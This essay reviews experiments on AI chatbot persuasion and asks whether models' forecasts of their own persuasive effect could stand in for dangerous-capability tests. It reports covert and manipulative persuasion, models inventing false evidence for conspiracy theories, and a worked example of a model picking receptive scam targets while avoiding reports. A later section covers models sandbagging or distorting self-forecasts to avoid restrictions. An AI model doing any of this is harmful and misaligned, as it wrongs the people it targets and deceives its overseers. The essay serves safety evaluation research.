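In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's original view. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

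Kalla reports the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's attitudes vary and allow comparisons between studies that use different scales. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The third row of the table assumes a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
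|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy | 1 point | 21 points |
| Equivalent on a 100-point scale | 1 point | 11 points |
| People needed for one extra supporter | About 100 | About 5 |

A model's forecast of 0.36 standard deviations would have been right for the open conversation but about ten times too high for the covert arguments. On the yes-or-no question, the same mistake would have produced a forecast about 20 times too high.

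The exact ratio is uncertain because the covert effect was so small. If the three groups were equally large and people's first and last ratings correlated at 0.8, the margin of error on 0.034 would be about 0.05. The true effect could then be zero, or as high as about 0.085. Even at the top of that range, a forecast of 0.36 would be about four times the true effect.

The yes-or-no result is also hard to predict from the change in attitudes. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would raise support by at most 14 points, but support rose by 21. Perhaps unusually many people were close to changing sides, or the two measures captured somewhat different things.

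### How often the topic came up

The covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the covert arguments worked as well on the people who heard them as the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), only about 9% of the group can have heard them. If everyone heard them, they were about a tenth as effective. For a user who has just asked about the policy, the model should forecast 0.36 standard deviations in the first case and 0.034 in the second.

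The frequency of the topic could also change which audience a persuader influences most. In this invented example, people who follow politics are harder to persuade but mention the policy more often:

| | Share who mention the policy | Effect on those who do | Average effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow politics | 30% | 6 points | 1.8 points |
| Don't follow politics | 5% | 14 points | 0.7 points |

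A model that had learned from paid conversations would predict that it had more influence on the second group, but in everyday use it would have more influence on the first.

Opinions slipping back during the eight weeks could explain part of the gap between the covert and open results, but probably not all of it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation had shrunk to the same share, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

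A chatbot that has to hide its aim might also argue less forcefully. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted those books, but 40.7% did when it was also told to conceal the promotion. Concealment therefore removed more than half of the 34-point increase from promotion.

Few other field experiments can show whether Kalla's result holds for other topics, partly because persuading people secretly raises ethical objections. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines an experiment in which covert AI accounts argued with people on ChangeMyView. The experiment ended early after an ethical backlash.

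### Persuading people to act

A model also needs to distinguish between forecasting what people will think and forecasting what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A control group discussed a neutral topic.

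The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, so a concealed aim doesn't prevent a large effect when the whole conversation is about the topic. This makes it more likely that Kalla's covert chatbot had little influence because the policy took up too little of people's conversations.

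The first experiment tested five models with three types of instruction each. Across these 15 conditions, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it were essentially uncorrelated (0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The strategies that changed attitudes most were therefore not generally the ones that produced the most signatures.

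These correlations are imprecise, because 15 conditions are compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.5, and eight strategies with an even higher one. Chance differences between the groups also push the measured correlation towards zero. The results for one particular strategy are clearer. In both experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to persuade people with facts and evidence about the issue:

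| | Facts about the issue | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.07 standard deviations |
| Signing, first experiment | +12 points | +13 points |
| Signing, second experiment | +16 points | +20 points |

In the first experiment, the factual approach produced slightly fewer extra signatures than the other instructions. A model that assumed actions follow attitudes would have predicted almost three times as many for the factual approach as for the others. A forecaster relying on Li and Ji's simulated participants, whose behaviour followed their beliefs too closely, would probably have made the same mistake.

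How much people said they had learned also predicted the effect on attitudes but not on actions. Across the 15 conditions, self-reported learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The second experiment gave almost the same figures, 0.85 and −0.16. A persuader that became more confident whenever a listener wrote "I didn't know that" might predict the listener's opinion better, but not whether they would sign.

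The choice of strategy mattered less for signing than for attitudes. Letting the model combine all the strategies worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. The weakest strategy, giving facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2. A forecast of 20 points for every strategy would have been within 4 points of each result. The effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so a single forecast for all the strategies would have been badly wrong for some of them.

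The most important result for forecasts about particular audiences is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who did. The researchers found that the upper limit of the attitude scale did not explain this difference. A possible reason is that people who already oppose nuclear weapons have little need of new arguments but may not have signed a petition. A model should therefore predict a larger effect on supporters for signatures and a larger effect on everyone else for attitudes.

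In the experiments with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over professional canvassers was larger for donations than for attitudes. AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, but less than twice as effective at changing attitudes. A model that predicted its fundraising lead from the attitude results alone would have underestimated it.

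Advice can also change what people do without changing much of what they believe. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but barely changed their understanding of economics or their explanations for inflation. Measuring only those beliefs would have missed most of the assistant's influence.

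### Whether everyday influence will stay small

Kalla's result may mean that experiments overstate AI's influence because they supply an audience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies measure attitude change under "enforced exposure". Tadepalli (2026) calls this "easy-mode persuasion" in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay published nine days before Kalla submitted his paper. Volunteers have agreed to pay attention, and Tadepalli suspects that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

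Tadepalli's most useful evidence comes from text-message canvassing before the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI chatbot. If talking to the chatbot had raised support by 21 points among those who replied, as Kalla's open conversation did, support among all the targeted voters would have risen by only 0.36 points (0.017 × 21). A forecast of 21 points would have been right for the voters who replied but about 60 times too high for all those targeted.

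His evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an election has no control group, so the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. A video also can't answer a viewer's objections, so even if the advertisements failed, that would be little evidence about whether conversations persuade people.

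Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which Kalla co-wrote. It estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If the estimate is right, the difficulty of getting attention reduces AI's advantage over ordinary campaigns but doesn't eliminate it.

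The difficulty of getting people's attention also complicates comparisons between chatbots and advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But the surveys provided an audience for both. In everyday life, an advertisement can interrupt people who are watching something else, whereas a chatbot can't hold a conversation unless they write back.

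The other interpretation is that everyday influence could grow as people use chatbots for longer and as persuaders choose their targets better. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes its result as a lower bound, because other prompts or larger models might persuade people more, and calls for research on long-term use. Kalla's chatbot also waited for users to mention one particular policy. A persuader that controlled a chatbot could have it raise the topic, or pursue several aims and argue for whichever came up.

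Chatbots already have some of the information needed for targeting. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and consider this when they ask how to vote. But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about their listeners added less than half a point to the models' persuasive effect. Knowing whom to approach, and when, may therefore matter more than tailoring the argument.

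A small average effect can still influence many people. If a chatbot raised support for a policy by 1 percentage point among ten million users, the policy would gain 100,000 supporters. If open conversations raised support by 21 points among 10,000 volunteers, it would gain 2,100.

For now, the evidence favours the first interpretation, because Kalla tested everyday use directly, while the arguments for growing influence are mostly about what might happen. Researchers could test those arguments by repeating his experiment with a chatbot that brings up the policy unprompted once a week. If the effect rose close to that of the open conversation, the main obstacle to everyday persuasion would be how rarely the topic comes up. If it stayed near 0.034 standard deviations, more opportunities to argue would not be enough to make the chatbot more persuasive.

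### What a forecast should specify

A model's forecast of its own persuasive success should name the audience, the setting, the measure and the delay before measurement, so that researchers can check it. For example, a model could predict, "Among UK adults who don't yet support this petition, a seven-minute text conversation will raise the share who sign by 8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, counted immediately afterwards."

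The delay alone can change the correct forecast. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants' moral judgements still showed an effect after two weeks. But if only about 40% of an effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 experiments, a model that predicts an immediate shift of 10 points should predict that about 4 points will remain a month later.

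For everyday use, the audience should include people who never start the conversation. The average effect on everyone the persuader tries to reach is then roughly

share who listen × effect on those who listen × share of the effect that lasts

If 20% of people listen, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40% of that effect lasts, the average lasting effect across everyone is 0.8 points. A model that overestimated each of these numbers by a quarter would forecast almost 1.6 points, nearly twice the true effect. Researchers should ask for the three estimates separately to see which one is wrong and correct it. The estimate of how far the conversation moves listeners has to describe people who choose to listen, who may be easier or harder to persuade than paid volunteers.

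## What overconfident forecasts mean for dangerous-capability evaluations

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a company or an outside group tests whether a model could cause serious harm, such as by manipulating people on a large scale. The company uses the results to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. If models could accurately forecast how far they would change people's minds, a company could ask a new model for its forecast instead of paying thousands of people to talk to it. If models are overconfident, those forecasts would be misleading.

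### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a large evaluation of this kind, with nine experiments on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro involving 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini wrote its own messages, but the researchers did not ask it to forecast the results.

The researchers distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They therefore measured both how far Gemini changed people's beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy) and how often it used manipulative techniques (its propensity).

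Each experiment covered public policy, finance or health in one country. People gave an initial view from 0 to 100, such as how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques with one of these groups, and not to deceive people or invent information with the other. The third group read a set of cards that favoured one option.

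Afterwards, people gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up part of their bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, and the researchers told them this at the end.

The control group in these experiments received one-sided cards instead of the neutral chat that Hackenburg and colleagues used. The results therefore compare Gemini with something like a one-sided leaflet, so they probably understate Gemini's full persuasive effect.

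### Results that varied by subject and country

Gemini did best in finance and worst in health. In this table, "both versions" means Gemini with and without the instructions to manipulate:

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their existing view | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the instructions to manipulate helped | Without the instructions, Gemini did worse than the cards |
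| Changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the version with the instructions beat the cards |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging, since people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The health cards were also more effective than the other cards, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

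The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or give up money, even though their existing views strengthened less often.

These differences may not all be due to Gemini. The researchers compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, without subtracting how often it occurred among people who only read the cards. If people in one country donate more readily regardless of what they read, that country will look easier to influence.

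How often Gemini used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how effective it was. In the policy conversations, a language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight such techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false claims of urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't, but Gemini was no more effective on policy with the instructions.

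Listeners changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of techniques and outcomes they examined. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear because a listener was already resisting.

### Whether a forecast could replace the experiments

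To replace this study, Gemini would have had to forecast 72 results, covering four outcomes in three subjects and three countries for both sets of instructions. A model that assumed manipulation works would have wrongly forecast a clear advantage for the manipulative version on policy, and one that forecast the same effect everywhere would have missed the weak results in health.

Gemini would also have had to forecast the effect of the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as an odds ratio that compares people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards. In this invented example, Gemini persuades the same share of people in two subjects:

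| | Changed sides after talking to Gemini | Changed sides after reading the cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Health | 30% | 25% | 1.3 |

Suppose a model had correctly forecast a 30% success rate for itself in both health and finance, but had assumed that the health cards were as weak as the finance cards. It would have forecast an odds ratio of 2.4 for health, which was not the evaluation's result.

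The newest models in Vivalt's study exaggerated effects only slightly, but they were not forecasting persuasion or their own effects. A company that wanted to rely on self-forecasts would first have to check them against results from people, and repeat the check for each new model in case the bias had changed.

A cheaper compromise would be to collect all 72 forecasts but run only three of the nine experiments, chosen at random. Large errors in those three would show that the other forecasts are unreliable, but small errors would be only mildly reassuring, because three experiments could easily miss the one combination of subject and country where the model is unusually persuasive. The forecasts would also need to be more accurate than estimates taken directly from the previous model's results, which require no new experiments.

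For now, self-forecasts are better suited to choosing which experiments to run first. If a model forecasts a much larger effect in finance than in health, a company with money for only one experiment has some reason to run it in finance.

### Overstating the average and missing a vulnerable group

If a company used self-forecasts in place of experiments, an overconfident model would appear more dangerous than it is. That error is not necessarily a safe one, because forecasts that are too high on average can still be far too low for the people most at risk.

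In this invented example, a tenth of listeners are unusually easy to influence, and the model forecasts the same effect for everyone:

| | Share of listeners | Actual effect | Forecast | Forecast after correcting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 90% | 4 points | 12 points | 6.6 points |
| Vulnerable group | 10% | 30 points | 12 points | 6.6 points |
| Average | | 6.6 points | 12 points | 6.6 points |

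If the company investigates any model with an average effect above 10 points, the forecast causes a false alarm. If it also investigates any model that moves a particular group by more than 20 points, the forecast misses a real danger. Correcting the average bias makes the second problem worse, because the forecast for the vulnerable group goes from 18 points too low to more than 23 points too low.

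Real listeners also differ in how easily a model can move them, although the differences in one large study were smaller than in this example. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. They estimated the gap in belief change between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. It combines the effects of both kinds of argument, so if those effects were equal in size, the model moved the hardest quarter by about 9 points in each direction and the easiest quarter by about 20. A forecast of 14 points for everyone would then be about 5 points too high for the first group and too low by a similar amount for the second.

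People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Trust in AI mattered little in most of the experiments on distrust described earlier. It may matter more for conspiracy theories, or those experiments may have been too small to detect its effect. Political views, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict how far people moved, so a model that based its forecasts on stereotypes about who believes conspiracy theories could misidentify the vulnerable group.

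Simulated listeners could mislead a company in similar ways. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to simulated participants about policy, it used manipulative techniques more often than with real people. They think this is probably because simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation. Simulations can also give wrong estimates of how persuasive a message is. PersuasionTrace's simulated listeners changed their views more in response to one repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. A simulated population will include vulnerable people only if its designers already know who they are and how they respond.

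Overestimates would do less damage if the company treated forecasts only as a reason to investigate, because a false alarm would then lead only to one unnecessary experiment. But this approach works only if the forecasts are never much too low, and a model that relied on research about human persuaders could easily underestimate its own effect.

### Choosing among 1,000 possible targets

Forecasts could also affect whom a model tries to persuade. Researchers normally choose the model's audience, but a model running a scam or an influence campaign might choose its own targets.

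Suppose a model has a list of 1,000 people. It has a 50% chance of persuading each of 200 receptive people and a 5% chance of persuading each of the other 800. Nobody would change their mind without the model. Each success gains the campaign 1 point, and each failure loses it 0.25 points because people who see through the attempt may complain. An attempt is therefore worth making only if the person has more than a 20% chance of being persuaded (0.25/1.25).

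| Model | Forecast for the receptive | Forecast for the others | Approached | Persuaded | Not persuaded | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 5% | 200 | 100 | 100 | +75 |
| Overconfident by 25 points | 75% | 30% | 1,000 | 140 | 860 | −75 |
| Right on average, no discrimination | 14% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident model approaches everyone and fails 86% of the time. It persuades 40 more people than the accurate model but also fails with 760 more. The model in the last row has no average bias, but its forecasts don't distinguish receptive people from the rest, so it approaches nobody.

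Failures matter more if they can end the campaign. Suppose each person who isn't persuaded has a 1% chance of reporting the model, and one report shuts it down. The accurate model would persuade about 63 people on average before it was shut down or ran out of receptive targets. The overconfident model would persuade about 16 if it went through the list in random order.

However, the overconfident model still ranks people correctly, since it forecasts a 75% chance of persuading receptive people and a 30% chance for the others. If it approached people from highest forecast to lowest, it would reach all the receptive people first and persuade about 65 people on average, slightly more than the accurate model. So overconfidence provides little protection if a model can identify receptive people, and an evaluator should worry more about that ability than about whether the forecasts are too high.

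Standard experiments would not reveal this ability. If researchers assigned listeners to the three models at random, each model would persuade 14%, and all three would look equally dangerous. In a better test, researchers would give a model descriptions of 1,000 volunteers and have it choose the 200 it expected to influence most on a harmless topic. The model would then talk to a random half of the chosen people and a random half of the rest, and the remaining people in each group would serve as controls. If the persuasive effect was much larger among the people it chose, the model could select its targets well.

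An overconfident model could still do more harm overall. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by interfering with their reasoning, even if it doesn't change their minds. By that standard, the overconfident model wrongs 1,000 people, compared with 200 for the accurate model.

### Forecasts that a model may not believe

A model's stated forecast may also differ from what it expects. Training may have taught it to sound modest or confident regardless of the evidence, or it could understate its abilities because it expects a high forecast to lead to restrictions.

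OpenAI studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as a possible source of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that future AI systems may be able to manipulate the evidence that developers use to judge their safety. A model could distort a self-forecast more easily than an experiment, because it would only have to write a different number rather than deliberately be less persuasive in its conversations.

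An honest model can forecast a small effect and then produce a large one, so this error alone does not prove dishonesty. It would be stronger evidence if a model gave lower forecasts whenever it learned that they would affect its release, or if it forecast failure with certain people but kept choosing to approach them.

Until researchers can tell honest forecasts from dishonest ones, companies should treat a high forecast as a good reason to test a model sooner, but should not treat a low forecast as a good reason to skip testing. A model acting to avoid testing would also give a low forecast.

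### Why self-forecasts might hardly matter

A sceptic could reply that these forecasts don't matter, because researchers can measure persuasion directly and a model can do harm without predicting that it will persuade anyone. If a model raises belief in a false claim by 12 points, the effect on listeners is the same whether it predicted 5 or 30.

The person running a campaign doesn't need the model's forecasts either. They can choose the targets, try several messages and repeat whichever works best. They could also get forecasts from another model, which might be just as good, since there is little evidence that models know their own abilities better than outsiders do.

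This objection is convincing when a person uses a model as a tool and researchers can test it in similar conditions. It is weaker when the model chooses on its own whom to approach, because its forecasts then affect who gets harmed.

It is also weaker where experiments would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues could not risk real harm to their participants, so they used invented products and small sums of money. Nobody should run an experiment to test whether a model can talk people in a mental health crisis into a dangerous decision. Forecasts might then be some of the only quantitative evidence available, but nobody could check them against results, so they would deserve little weight. Experiments on safer topics would still be a better guide to what the model can do.

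### Separating ability from willingness

A model's actual influence also depends on whether it follows instructions to persuade. Experiments by Costello and colleagues show why a forecast has to separate ability from willingness. In these experiments, the models wrote their own arguments for human listeners, but again no model forecast its effect.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for the theory or against it. A separate check by an AI system with web access rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

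| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

These are before-and-after changes, since there was no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because people in similar earlier experiments barely changed their beliefs after chatting about something unrelated.

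GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version argued for the theory 97% of the time when told to. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its persuasive effect by about 60% when it argued for the theory, but hardly changed its effect when it argued against the theory.

The instruction worked partly by making GPT-4o less willing. It failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average across all conversations was +4.6 points, so the effect where GPT-4o did argue for the theory must have been about

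(4.6 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.9 points

About 4 points of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6 therefore came from weaker arguments, and about 3 came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't comply. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments mattered at least as much as non-compliance, to which Costello and colleagues largely attribute the reduction. The split is uncertain because GPT-4o may have complied less often on theories that are harder to defend.

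Truthful claims could still mislead, because GPT-4o could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. Under the instruction, only 5.9% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, yet belief still rose. A forecaster that assumed a truthful model can't promote falsehoods would therefore have underestimated GPT-4o's effect.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models. The researchers explicitly allowed these models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they had instructions to argue for the theory:

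| Model | Followed the instructions | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Its negative result is therefore almost no evidence of how persuasive it would be if someone removed its safeguards. A company that looked only at the last column might conclude that GPT-5.2 lacked the ability to persuade, although the result mostly reflects its unwillingness to try.

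The distinction also changes what counts as a correct self-forecast. If a model complies with probability a, its average effect is

a × (effect when it complies) + (1 − a) × (effect when it doesn't)

If GPT-5.2 raised belief by 20 points in the 21% of conversations where it complied, it must have lowered belief by about 23 points in the others to produce the average of −14. A forecast of 20 points would then be right about its ability but 34 points too high for the average conversation. Researchers should therefore ask the model to forecast both how likely it is to comply and how large its effect will be if it does.

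Even an accurate forecast of belief would be a poor guide to how far a conspiracy theory might spread. Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, the proportion rose by about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Yet these two models had changed beliefs at least as much when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it.

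### Persuasion in company and EU rules

The leading AI companies have written frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are much less definite about persuasion than about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of dangerous capability, which no longer include persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change in April 2025. For persuasion, the company instead relies on its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

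OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May and written to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

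Monitoring has the advantage of covering real users and real campaigns, but it finds problems only after people have been exposed to them. A company can also see who used its model more easily than whose mind the model changed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level for manipulation, which the company labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The framework also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches the level. These may draw on test results, expert judgement and other information, so models' forecasts of their own persuasive success could in principle contribute, but the framework doesn't mention them.

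Google DeepMind (2026) presents the capability level as a way to track models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour. It is unclear how large an effect would count as substantial, because Gemini's odds ratios came from low-stakes choices about invented products and the framework gives no rule for converting them into severe harm.

Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. Manipulation appears there mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its users or overseers. A separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 covers harmful manipulation and uses tiers to judge models' capabilities.

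The EU has the firmest rules on whether developers must assess manipulation. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers developers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and reduce any that they judge unacceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

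None of these documents appears to require developers to ask a model how persuasive it expects to be. That is reasonable while nobody has shown that the answers are accurate. But a company that already runs experiments with people could record the model's forecasts beforehand with little extra work. If Google DeepMind had asked Gemini 3 Pro for its 72 forecasts before the experiments began, it could now test directly whether the model predicted its own effect on people in different countries.
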